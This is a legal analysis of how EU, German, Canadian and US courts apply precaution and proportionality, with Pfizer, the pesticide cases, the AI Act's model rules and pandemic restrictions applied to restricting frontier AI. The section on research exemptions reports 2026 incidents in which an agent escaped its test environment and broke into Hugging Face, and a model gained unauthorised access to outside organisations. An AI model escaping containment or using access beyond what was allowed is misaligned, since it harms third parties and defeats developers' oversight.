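The judges ruled that authorities may act without conclusive evidence of whether a risk is real or how serious its effects would be. But they may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. *Precautionary Principle*, a case note, quotes the court's description of such a risk as "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". To justify action, a risk must have adequate support in the scientific data available at the time.

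The court also ruled out zero risk as a standard. Nobody can prove that an additive will never do harm, so an authority that insisted on such proof could ban anything. The EU judges were limiting the power to forbid a dangerous technology, but the German judges had reasoned similarly in *Kalkar* to explain why the state may license one.

Within these limits, the court held that politicians decide how much risk is too much for society. They should consider how severe and how reversible the harm would be, and whether it might appear only after a delay. Scientists assess the risk itself, and must do so as thoroughly as the circumstances allow. The court called independent and transparent scientific advice an important safeguard against arbitrary measures.

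Pfizer's best argument was that the Council had gone against the EU's own scientific committee. The judges replied that such a committee has scientific legitimacy but no democratic mandate, so its opinion does not bind the institutions. However, an institution that departs from the opinion must explain why, and its reasons must be at least as scientific as the opinion. The court found that the Council had met this condition by relying on the reports of the other expert bodies, parts of the committee's own analysis, and a new Danish experiment with live rats.

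If a court applied this rule to AI, a regulator could restrict a model that its scientific advisers considered safe, but it would have to answer them with evidence of similar quality rather than a minister's general unease about AI.

### Why the ban was proportionate

The court then asked whether the ban was proportionate, and treated weighing costs and benefits as one form of that test. Because the Council has wide discretion in agricultural policy, the court would have struck down the ban only if it had been manifestly inappropriate.

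Pfizer argued that overprescribing by doctors was the main cause of antibiotic resistance, so banning a feed additive would achieve little. The court did not think this made the ban unsuitable, since authorities may tackle one cause of a problem even if another contributes more. An AI developer who argued that laboratories abroad contribute more to a risk would probably get a similar answer.

On necessity, Pfizer would have preferred the authorities to monitor resistance and wait for further research. Waiting was not an equally effective alternative, because if the fear was justified, resistance would have kept spreading in the meantime, perhaps irreversibly. The Council had also required a review of the ban in light of new research, which made the ban easier to defend.

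In the final balancing, the judges noted that farmers could raise animals without growth promoters, even if it cost more. They held that public health takes precedence over economic interests and can justify substantial losses for particular companies.

The evidence in *Pfizer* was incomplete, but it was known that bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The dispute was about whether resistance from this use reached patients. A developer could argue that nobody has described the steps to an AI catastrophe in comparable detail. The state would then have to describe those steps, much as the complainant in the CERN case would have had to.

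### Pesticides and bees

Later rulings kept to this line. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, a type of insecticide, because of the danger to bees. Insurance Journal's *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides* (2021) reports that farmers could no longer use them on maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals, but could still use them on other crops, such as sugar beet. Bayer and Syngenta sued and lost in the EU General Court's *Cases T‑429/13 and T‑451/13* (2018). (The General Court is the new name of the Court of First Instance.)

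The EU had already approved these substances, so the Commission had to show that they no longer met the conditions for approval. The Commission succeeded, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, because the EU had considerably tightened its requirements on harm to bees and its food safety authority had identified risks. The judges found no manifest error and no misuse of the precautionary principle or proportionality.

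Bayer appealed, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in *Case C‑499/18 P* (2021). It repeated that authorities may restrict a product if studies are inconclusive about whether a risk exists or how large it is, but real harm remains likely if the risk materialises. A Bayer spokesperson complained that the ruling seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence, even if it is not new. The complaint is more accurate about reviewing approvals than about restricting products, because the Commission must still show that the conditions for approval are no longer met before it can impose a restriction.

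On the day it ruled against Bayer, the General Court annulled most of the Commission's restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in a case brought by BASF. It did so because the Commission had not assessed what the restrictions would cost compared with doing nothing. The Commission's own guidelines on precaution required such an assessment.

In EU law, the precautionary principle may justify a restriction without making it mandatory in all circumstances, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Case Law*, a digest of pesticide rulings. Whether an authority invokes the principle generally depends on the level of protection it has chosen.

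### The AI Act's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act of 2024 regulates many uses of AI, from recruitment to border control. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that arises from capabilities at or near the frontier, can spread widely, and may seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

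Nobody can measure such a risk directly, so the Act starts from computing power. It presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The consultancy inno3 writes in *Open source and AI* that about a dozen suppliers worldwide exceed this threshold. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet the threshold. They may argue that their model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. According to its guidance, the Commission can also adjust the threshold, or designate a model trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk because of its test results, number of users or access to tools.

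Providers of these models do not need permission to train or release them. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attacks. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which most of the relevant providers have signed, or by other adequate means.

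The Commission enforces the rules through its AI Office. It can demand information, test a model, require the provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In September 2026, a journalist asked a Commission spokesman about incidents with OpenAI's agents, and he mentioned recalls "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

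Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may require a provider to reduce risks if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It may also require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the only condition for this is the general one that measures be necessary and appropriate. Read literally, the Act sets a clearer evidence threshold for the milder measure. A court would probably demand at least as much evidence for a withdrawal, since *Pfizer* requires scientific support for any precautionary restriction and a withdrawal burdens the provider more.

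### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the digital omnibus, postponed much of the AI Act but left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

| Rules | Apply from | Effect of the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | 2 August 2025; for models already on the market before then, 2 August 2027 | None |
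| The Commission's powers to enforce these duties | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Bans on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | Added |
| Duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 | Postponed |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Postponed |

Under the omnibus, the Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity through a separate legal act. It publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and providers may rely on a code it finds adequate.

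The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their special duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules. The Commission may ask for as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including access to its weights, and may require the provider to turn off logging that would record the evaluation. Before imposing a fine, it must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. In urgent cases, it may keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, but only if there is both a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act.

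### Research and escaped agents

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but not tests in real-world conditions.

Academic researchers usually publish their models and code along with their papers, which may take their work outside the AI Act's protections for basic research. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the drafters overlooked this practice, so researchers who share their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face may have to follow the same rules as large companies without the time, money or expertise to do so. A university that shares a model free of charge could argue that it is not supplying the model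 on the market, because the Act defines that as a commercial activity. But the definition also covers free products, and many academic projects have commercial partners. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* likewise finds it increasingly hard to distinguish laboratory from real-world testing, and scientific from commercial aims.

The compute threshold protects universities from the systemic-risk duties better than the exemptions do. Few academic groups could afford a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so their models will rarely trigger these duties, even if published. The exemptions matter more to companies, which test their models extensively before release.

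In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office asked both companies for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers objected that the research exemption places testing outside the Act. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) also raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

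The wording of Article 2(8) supports the lawyers. An escaped agent acts in the real world, but the Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an accident. The Commission could reply that Article 55 requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from the *development* of a model, a duty that would mean little if everything before release were exempt. It could also argue that a model the company already uses in its own work has entered service. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, thinks there is a case for applying the Act to such internal use. No court has ruled on either argument.

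The exemptions therefore protect commercial research before release more clearly than academic research at publication. If the main danger is that a company loses control of a model it is still testing, the Act offers the least protection at the stage when that danger first arises.

### The model rules under the Charter

In 2020 the Court of Justice held that Hungary violated the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and the freedom of research (Article 13) by imposing new conditions on foreign universities. The Court has not decided whether a company that trains a model for sale can rely on Article 13. Mandatory evaluations and incident reports would in any case interfere with Article 16, because they make it harder to run a business.

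The duties should meet Article 52(1)'s requirements on legal basis and essence, because they are in the Act itself and leave companies free to research and sell models. The interim power to keep a model off the market is easier to challenge because it appears in an implementing regulation that the Commission issued under provisions on evaluation and fining procedures. The Court of Justice has held that the EU legislature itself must make the essential choices when a measure seriously interferes with fundamental rights. The Commission would answer that the Act already allows it to restrict models, and the regulation only lets it do so sooner.

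The aim will hardly be controversial, because EU law recognises health, safety and fundamental rights as interests. *Pfizer* also requires that the risk be more than conjecture, and the incidents of 2026 help the Commission meet that requirement. Its scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The break-ins are evidence that agents can act outside the limits their developers set, but much weaker evidence for a catastrophe with very many deaths, which would require further steps that nobody has observed.

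#### Is compute a suitable proxy?

Compute has practical advantages as a basis for regulation. A company has to plan a large training run, so before the model exists it knows roughly how much compute the run will take. Regulators can check that figure more easily than a claim about capabilities. More training compute has also generally produced more capable models.

But the relation between compute and capability is loose and changes over time. Better training methods let a company reach the same capabilities with less compute, so some models below a fixed threshold will be as capable as earlier models above it. Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or improve a model's results by giving it more time to work on each problem. The threshold can also cover models that are well behind the frontier or have safeguards that make them harmless.

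These errors would probably not make the rule unsuitable. EU courts ask whether a measure contributes to its aim and pursues it consistently, and the Act allows both types of error to be corrected. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and the provider of a harmless model above it can try to rebut the presumption. Crossing the threshold also creates only a duty to examine the model and address the findings. A crude threshold is acceptable for deciding which models to examine, but it would be much harder to defend as the sole reason for withdrawing a model, because it does not measure what that model can do.

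A developer might call the Act inconsistent because it regulates released models but exempts much of the testing that comes before. The Commission could defend the exemption as a concession to Article 13, and *Pfizer* allows authorities to deal with part of a problem. Poor enforcement would be a more practical objection. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. But a rule contributes something to its aim even if an understaffed office enforces it imperfectly.

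#### Would a lighter duty do?

The obvious alternatives are a voluntary code, a duty only to publish test results, or a duty to act only after a model has proved dangerous. A voluntary code does not bind a company that refuses to sign it, and a duty to publish does not oblige anyone to fix the problems the tests reveal. Waiting until a model has proved dangerous has the same defect as Pfizer's proposal to wait, because someone must examine the model to find out whether it is dangerous. A court that required an alternative to be equally effective would be unlikely to prefer any of these.

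The case for lighter measures is stronger for individual decisions. If limited access to a model would answer the AI Office's questions, a demand for its weights would not be necessary. The implementing regulation requires access to be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The AI Office has also said on the European Commission's AI Act help site that it prefers to start with technical talks with providers and may use its formal powers if those talks are not enough.

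#### What the burden must be worth

Testing and reporting cost a frontier developer little compared with training the model. They resemble the disclosure duty in the earlier example based on Alexy's formula, which passed even when the state's premises were merely not evidently false. EU courts do not use the formula, but their case law suggests a similar result. In *Pfizer*, incomplete evidence was enough to uphold a complete ban on a product's most important farming use in Europe.

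Withdrawal would be a serious burden. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so a company that won its case after three years, the time *Pfizer* took, would get back a model that was already obsolete. The fipronil judgment suggests that the Commission should at least compare the effects of withdrawing the model with those of leaving it available. It would have to consider the effects on users who rely on the model and on the research they do with it. If the evidence showed only that agents sometimes break into computers, the Commission would have a good case for requiring better containment and a weaker one for a recall.

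The EU's lawmakers made a similar assessment when they added the new bans on sexual images. Recital 14 of the omnibus calls the bans justified interferences with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and notes that they are narrow. Recital 12 adds that providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images. But the lawmakers were responding to harm that had already happened to identifiable victims, so their reasoning offers little guidance on a catastrophe that may never happen.

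### Is the Act really based on risk?

The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that parts of the AI Act are not truly risk-based. In his view, lawmakers considered the dangers of AI without properly weighing its benefits, relied too little on empirical evidence, and sorted systems into fixed categories instead of assessing them case by case.

His first criticism is serious under the proportionality test, because a category that ignores benefits can burden a useful system as heavily as a useless one. The criticism is weaker against the model rules, which leave most of a model's benefits intact because they do not forbid it, but it would apply fully to a model's withdrawal.

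Lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, so the Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not examine them. A challenger could combine this with Ebers's point about evidence and cite the fipronil case. But that case concerned a Commission measure. When the Czech Republic challenged an EU firearms law for lack of an impact assessment, the Court of Justice held in 2019 that the legislature may also use other sources, as long as it has enough information to judge proportionality.

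Fixed categories treat some systems unfairly, but they let companies know their duties in advance. The rules for AI models are less rigid than Ebers's general criticism implies, because providers can contest the presumption and the Commission can look at individual models.

Neves approaches the Act through the freedom to conduct a business, the right that most directly protects developers. Defenders of graded duties instead draw on safety engineering. They read the Act as requiring companies to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing each risk until the burden of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. They treat the residual risk as acceptable. On this reading, terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art" make the duties proportionate, because the provider of a dangerous system must do more than the provider of a harmless one.

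The approach works well for harms that engineers can estimate. For a catastrophe without precedent, nobody knows how much a safeguard reduces the risk, so it is impossible to say when another would be too burdensome. The German concept of residual risk has the same difficulty, but in Germany parliament decides how much risk the public must accept. Under the EU's code of practice, providers of the largest models begin by defining for themselves which systemic risks are acceptable. This burdens their rights less than a fixed official standard would, but it also lets companies with a financial interest in the answer make the first judgment about public safety.

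### Cases before the EU courts

By early December 2026, no challenge to the model rules was publicly known. The first two cases to invoke the AI Act at the Court of Justice, C-806/24 and C-245/25, concern Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with AI (Smith, 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*). An action by Elon Musk's AI company at the EU General Court, *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), concerns a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and is not a dispute about AI (Agence Europe, *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA*).

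A company generally has about two months to challenge an EU law directly, and must show that the law affects it in a special way. For the AI Act's original rules, that period ended in 2024. A developer can still argue that the rules are invalid when it challenges a decision based on them, such as a fine or an order to withdraw a model, or when a national court refers the question to the Court of Justice. The first ruling on the model rules will therefore probably come in a case brought by a company that the Commission has already penalised. The company could ask the court to suspend the decision until it rules, but Pfizer's failed request in 1999 suggests that lost revenue alone would not be enough.

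## Pandemic restrictions in Germany, Canada and the United States

Courts in different countries seldom rule on the same danger, but after Covid-19 spread in 2020, judges in Germany, Canada and the United States all heard challenges to restrictions on meeting, travelling or worshipping together. In each country, officials had imposed restrictions before anyone knew how well each one worked. The cases therefore show how courts apply the proportionality test and the American tiers of scrutiny to the same threat.

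Pandemic restrictions are a limited guide to restrictions on AI, because the disease was already killing people. By the time the US Supreme Court first ruled on a pandemic restriction, in May 2020, more than 100,000 Americans had died. Judges didn't have to decide whether the harm was real, only whether a restriction would reduce it enough to justify the burden. A government that feared a catastrophe from frontier models would have to argue both points.

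### The German curfew

In April 2021 the German parliament passed restrictions known as the federal emergency brake. They took effect automatically in any city or district where the seven-day total of new infections exceeded 100 per 100,000 inhabitants for three days in a row. Residents then had to stay indoors from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and a household could meet only one outsider at a time, along with that person's children under 14. The curfew had exceptions for work, emergencies, childcare and, until midnight, solitary exercise.

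Opponents asked the Federal Constitutional Court to suspend the curfew at once. It refused on 5 May, but stressed in *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews imposed by federal law* (2021) that this did not mean the curfew was constitutional. The full ruling came on 19 November, after the law had expired. In the court's *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), eight judges unanimously upheld the curfew and the contact limits. They began by holding that restrictions against a pandemic must meet ordinary constitutional standards in every respect.

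Protecting life and keeping hospitals working were plainly legitimate aims, but the judges also asked at this stage whether parliament had good enough grounds for believing the danger was real. They held that if a measure seriously interferes with rights, the state may not simply resolve factual doubts against the people burdened by the measure. However, if the state is protecting very important interests and the science is still tentative, parliament need only have assessed the available information in a tenable way. The judges reasoned that an elected legislature has to settle conflicts between important interests even when the facts are uncertain.

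The evidence of danger was strong. On the day the law was enacted, intensive care units held 5,049 Covid patients, a more contagious variant was spreading, and only 6.9 per cent of the population had received two doses of vaccine. Experts disagreed about how the pandemic would develop and how to respond, but the judges noted that nobody had produced reliable findings that the danger was minimal. That point would help the state less in a dispute over AI, because a developer could answer that there are no reliable findings that the danger is large either.

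The evidence for the curfew itself was weaker. The twelve scientific and medical bodies that answered the court's written questions agreed that fewer contacts mean fewer infections. But experts had not settled what curfews add, and could not fully separate a curfew's effect from that of other measures in force at the same time. The judges still found the curfew suitable. People on their way to a private gathering usually have to cross public space, so a ban on being outside would prevent or shorten evening gatherings indoors, where most infections happened. Parliament did not need unequivocal empirical proof that this would work. The judges assessed the law by what parliament knew at the time, so it would not have become unsuitable if the forecast had turned out wrong.

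At the necessity stage, the judges found no milder alternative that was clearly as effective. Masks and ventilation reduce the risk of infection when people meet but do not remove it, and vaccination was too slow. Checking private gatherings at night instead of enforcing a curfew would have required police to enter people's homes. The complainants also argued that the authorities should first enforce the existing rules properly. The judges replied that enforcement was the job of Germany's states, and that parliament had passed the federal law because the states applied the rules differently.

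At the balancing stage, the judges described the curfew as a serious interference that reached into nearly every private relationship. They also required an assessment of all the pandemic restrictions together, because burdens that are tolerable alone can add up to an intolerable one. (An AI developer subject to registration, testing, security and liability rules could make the same argument.) They weighed the interference against the danger to life, and took into account the curfew's exceptions, its timing during hours when most people sleep, and its short duration of about two months. They concluded that parliament's compromise was acceptable, but added that extensive curfews are conceivable only in situations of extreme danger.

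As in the genetic engineering case, the court left parliament a wide margin of assessment, even though the burden was much heavier. The ruling is difficult to reconcile with Alexy's weight formula, which the judges did not use. A serious interference, a serious danger and merely plausible premises give a result of 2, as they did for the training ban, so under the formula the curfew should have failed. A judge applying the formula could still uphold it by giving life extra abstract weight, or by calling the curfew moderate because it was short and had many exceptions. A judge could also rate the premises as reliable overall because the danger itself was so well documented. A state that wanted to ban AI training could not easily use this last argument.

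### The Newfoundland travel ban

Newfoundland and Labrador, a province in eastern Canada with a vulnerable population and health system, closed its borders to most non-residents in the spring of 2020. Kimberley Taylor, who lived in Nova Scotia, asked to enter after her mother died unexpectedly. Officials refused her request on 8 May but reversed their decision on 16 May. She and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association challenged the ban in court, arguing that it violated the mobility rights in section 6 of the Charter.

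In September 2020, Justice Donald Burrage of the province's Supreme Court, a trial court, agreed that the ban limited her rights but upheld it under the *Oakes* test. He found that protecting residents from illness and death caused by infected travellers was a pressing aim, and that keeping travellers out was rationally connected to it. Most of the argument was about minimal impairment. Taylor's side proposed self-isolation for arrivals, with testing, contact tracing and a narrower ban for high-risk travellers. Burrage found that this would reduce infections but was not an adequate substitute for the ban. Law360 Canada's *Civil liberties group to appeal border ban ruling in Newfoundland and Labrador* (2020) quotes his conclusion that "the collective benefit to the population as a whole must prevail".

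Burrage relied on the precautionary principle to reach this result, but Labelle Eastaugh, in *The Precautionary Principle as a Justification for Limiting Constitutional Rights*, objects that the principle has no single meaning. The weakest form means only that scientific uncertainty does not bar the state from acting. Under the strongest, the state should prohibit an activity that might do serious harm unless those who want to pursue it show that it is safe. He thinks Canadian courts moved from the weak form towards the strong one during the pandemic without noticing. The same shift would matter greatly for AI, because developers would have to prove their models harmless instead of the government having to justify a ban.

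Labelle Eastaugh also shows how the principle affected the search for alternatives. An aim such as protecting people from illness leaves open how much protection the government wants, so it could support a policy meant to cut infections by 20 per cent or one meant to cut them by 90 per cent. Burrage seems to have assumed that precaution required the greatest possible suppression of the virus, and by that standard any milder scheme falls short almost by definition. The health officer had better reasons. There was some evidence that not all travellers would isolate themselves, and a province with few cases could realistically hope to keep the virus out almost entirely. Labelle Eastaugh would have had the court examine that judgment openly instead of presenting it as obedience to a principle.

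Appeal courts in Ontario and British Columbia cited Burrage's approach with approval. Outside the pandemic, Canadian judges had been less receptive to precaution. In a 2019 case about vaping, a Quebec judge wrote that a government cannot justify a proven limit on rights merely by saying it is acting out of precaution, especially if the risks are only potential and unknown. In 2020 an Ontario court rejected a rule that kept everyone with only one eye from meeting the vision standard for a driver's licence, although the province had also invoked precaution. These two rulings would help an AI developer more than *Taylor*, because neither government could point to a mounting death toll.

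In 2023 the province's Court of Appeal declined to decide Taylor's appeal because the ban had been lifted and the dispute no longer had any practical effect. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed and decided the case on 13 February 2026. York University's *Travel Bans in Taylor v Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026) describes the ruling as the Court's first decision on a constitutional challenge to a Covid emergency measure. All nine judges held that the ban had limited Taylor's mobility rights and that the limit was justified. They disagreed only about which part of section 6 protects travel between provinces.

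The province and several interveners had asked the court to build the precautionary principle into the *Oakes* test. BLG's *Extreme circumstances call for extreme measures* (2026) reports that the majority declined because the test already gives governments considerable deference when the evidence is inconclusive. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador*, the majority also thought the principle lacked a clear legal framework and could cause confusion, though judges may still mention it. On minimal impairment, Slaw's *Summaries Sunday* (2026) reports that the court did not demand perfection or hindsight and found none of the proposed alternatives similarly effective.

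The ruling gives Labelle Eastaugh much of what he wanted, since a government can no longer treat precaution as a separate reason for limiting a right. It does less to make governments specify the level of protection they seek. The majority again described the aim as preventing illness and death from a virus that travellers brought in, without saying how many infections would be acceptable. A Canadian government could similarly define its aim as the lowest achievable risk of an AI catastrophe and then reject every alternative to a training ban as less effective. A developer challenging the ban would need to make the government state how much risk it would accept.

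### Worship in California and New York

The American cases went differently because the complainants were mostly religious groups. In *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, in May 2020, the US Supreme Court refused by five votes to four to block a Californian rule that limited religious services to a quarter of a building's capacity and at most 100 people. Explaining his vote, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who answer to voters should have broad latitude where the medicine and science are uncertain, and that unelected judges lack the expertise to second-guess them. A German or Canadian judge would have recognised this reasoning.

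Roberts also compared church services with concerts, lectures and film screenings, which California restricted at least as strictly. The state was more lenient only with places such as grocery shops and banks, where people do not sit together in large groups for a long time. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, compared churches with restaurants, offices and hair salons instead and saw discrimination. In July the Court also declined to intervene in Nevada, where casinos could fill half their capacity while churches could admit only 50 people.

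The majority changed in November, when the Court blocked New York's limits on attendance at worship by five votes to four in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. New York had divided areas with outbreaks into coloured zones. Services could have ten worshippers in a red zone and 25 in an orange zone, according to Jackson & Campbell's *SCOTUS Opinion*. The Court applied strict scrutiny because New York treated houses of worship more harshly than comparable secular places. Businesses that the state considered essential, including acupuncture clinics and campgrounds, could admit as many people as they liked even in a red zone.

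The Court accepted that stopping Covid was a compelling interest, but found that the attendance limits were not narrowly tailored. New York could have tied attendance to the size of the building, and some of the churches affected had more than 1,000 seats. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority was wrong to compare churches with shops, where people do not sit and sing together for an hour. She thought the closer comparison was with cinemas and concert halls, which New York had closed.

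*Tandon v. Newsom*, decided in April 2021, turned the comparison into a general rule. California limited all gatherings in private homes, religious or secular, to members of three households, which prevented some residents from holding Bible study and prayer meetings. The Court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the limit for religious gatherings, because California let people from more than three households mix in shops, hair salons and restaurants. The majority held that a state must satisfy strict scrutiny whenever it treats *any* comparable secular activity better than religious exercise. Whether two activities are comparable depends on the risk they pose, not on why people gather. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that California had treated prayer at home the same as every other gathering at home, and that the law required no more.

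These results depended on whether secular businesses faced the same restrictions, not on how dangerous the virus was. Under *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a neutral law that applies to everyone needs no special justification even if it makes worship harder. Had California also closed its shops, salons and restaurants, it could probably have kept the three-household limit, although the danger from each prayer meeting would have been the same. The majority did not consider whether the lives saved were worth the loss of worship, as a German court would at the balancing stage.

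The *Tandon* rule protects religious exercise, so developers cannot use it directly. A law that restricted one company's models but exempted equally risky ones would normally face only rational-basis review, unless it also restricted speech or another specially protected right.

### Disagreement and alternatives

The three courts treated unsettled science differently. The German court gave parliament more discretion because of it, and the Canadian court saw it as a reason to defer to the health officer. In *Tandon* it counted against the state, which had to show that worship at home was more dangerous than the activities it allowed, even when worshippers took the same precautions. California could explain why homes might be riskier, for example because people stay longer and ventilation is poorer, but the majority did not think such general concerns proved that they were.

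German and American judges also reached opposite conclusions about whether masks and distancing could replace a ban on gatherings. The German judges rejected these measures because they are less effective than not meeting at all. The American majority did not require them to work as well as a ban. It reasoned that a state that accepts such precautions in a salon must explain why they are not enough at a prayer meeting.

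Some German complainants had made a similar comparison, arguing that parliament should have regulated workplaces more strictly. The judges answered that stricter workplace rules were not a milder measure, because they would only have shifted the burden to other people. Courts applying the American rule find inconsistencies that courts applying the German one can miss. But the American rule also gives a state a reason to restrict more activities, and it does not protect people from restrictions that are evenhanded but far too strict.

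### Time limits and better evidence

In the German ruling, a short restriction counted as a lighter burden, though the judges acknowledged that nobody can make up for a missed meeting later. A law that was constitutional when parliament passed it can also become unconstitutional for the future if its assumptions no longer hold. Most importantly, a legislature that acts on an uncertain forecast must in effect look for better evidence, because the longer the restriction stays in force, the less the legislature may rely on that forecast if it could have obtained better information.

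The emergency brake met these demands fairly easily. Parliament had already made the Robert Koch Institute, the national public health agency, responsible for collecting and evaluating data on infections. The restrictions ended automatically in any district where infections stayed below the threshold for five working days, and applied nowhere after 11 June. When the law was passed, it was unclear whether vaccinated people could still infect others, so parliament authorised the government to exempt them later, and the government did so on 8 May. The Federal Constitutional Court left open whether a longer pandemic would have required stricter standards for the data.

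The Canadian judges had less reason to consider changing evidence, because they were reviewing a decision from the first months of the pandemic. Mach (2026) reports in *SCC says Newfoundland and Labrador COVID-19 travel ban breached rights* that the majority found the health benefits outweighed "temporary" limits on movement. The refusal to use hindsight protects officials who had to decide quickly, but it would be a poor defence for a government that kept the same ban for years without checking whether it still needed it.

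In the United States, Justice Neil Gorsuch argued in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn, New York v. Andrew M. Cuomo* (Gorsuch, 2020) that the time for deference had passed and that the First Amendment applies in a crisis too. He wrote that the reasoning Roberts had given in May had "expired according to its own terms", a passage later quoted in a court filing by the NCLA, a civil liberties group. Better evidence does not fully explain the change, because the Court's membership had also changed. The four *South Bay* dissenters were all in the *Diocese* majority, and the fifth vote came from Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the Court a month earlier after the death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Roberts, now in the minority, thought the New York limits seemed too strict but saw no need to block them because the governor had already reclassified the areas in question.

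The U.S. Supreme Court blocked New York's limits about seven weeks after the governor introduced them, soon enough to help the complainants. The German ruling came months after the curfew had ended, and the final Canadian ruling came nearly six years after the travel ban began.

A government that wanted to restrict AI on weak evidence could follow the German example by setting an expiry date, paying for research in the meantime and renewing the restriction only if the findings supported it. This would be harder than in a pandemic, when infections produced new data every day. A catastrophe that has not happened produces no data, and a halt to training would also prevent researchers from testing the models in dispute. The German duty to rely on better information applies only where the legislature could have obtained it, so a government might argue that no better evidence was available and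 keep renewing the restriction on its original forecast. A developer could answer that the government should at least have studied existing models and smaller experiments before renewing the restriction.

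## Publishing dangerous knowledge in the United States

The pandemic rules limited where people could go and whom they could meet. American courts are much stricter when the government tries to stop people from publishing information, even information that might help someone kill. They are most suspicious of a prior restraint, meaning an order or rule that stops publication before it happens. A prior restraint forces readers to take the government's word that a text is dangerous, whereas if the state prosecutes the writer after publication, readers have at least seen the text and can judge the danger.

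AI developers publish research papers, program code and the weights of trained models. The law on papers comes mainly from disputes with the press, and the law on code from disputes over encryption software in the 1990s. Neither settles what the government may do about weights.

### The Pentagon Papers standard

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that Minnesota had used to shut down a newspaper for its attacks on local officials. The Court said the government might still block publication in a few cases, such as when a newspaper planned to print the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

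Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Supreme Court refused by six votes to three in *New York Times v. United States* (1971). Its unsigned, three-paragraph opinion held that courts must presume a prior restraint unconstitutional, and that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying one.

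All nine justices wrote separately. Lawyers usually quote the standard from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion, which only one colleague joined. Stewart voted against the government because he could not say that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation or its people. Justice William Brennan was stricter and ruled out any restraint based on surmise or conjecture, but he left open whether a court could, even in peacetime, suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

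Stewart required near certainty of harm and did not suggest that a larger disaster would need less, unlike the German judges in the CERN case, who required less probability as the possible harm grew.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later a trial judge applied this standard to an article about nuclear weapons. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written the article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The editors wanted to show that official secrecy protected no one and kept citizens out of the debate on nuclear policy. In February 1979 they sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department answered that much of the article was secret by law and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

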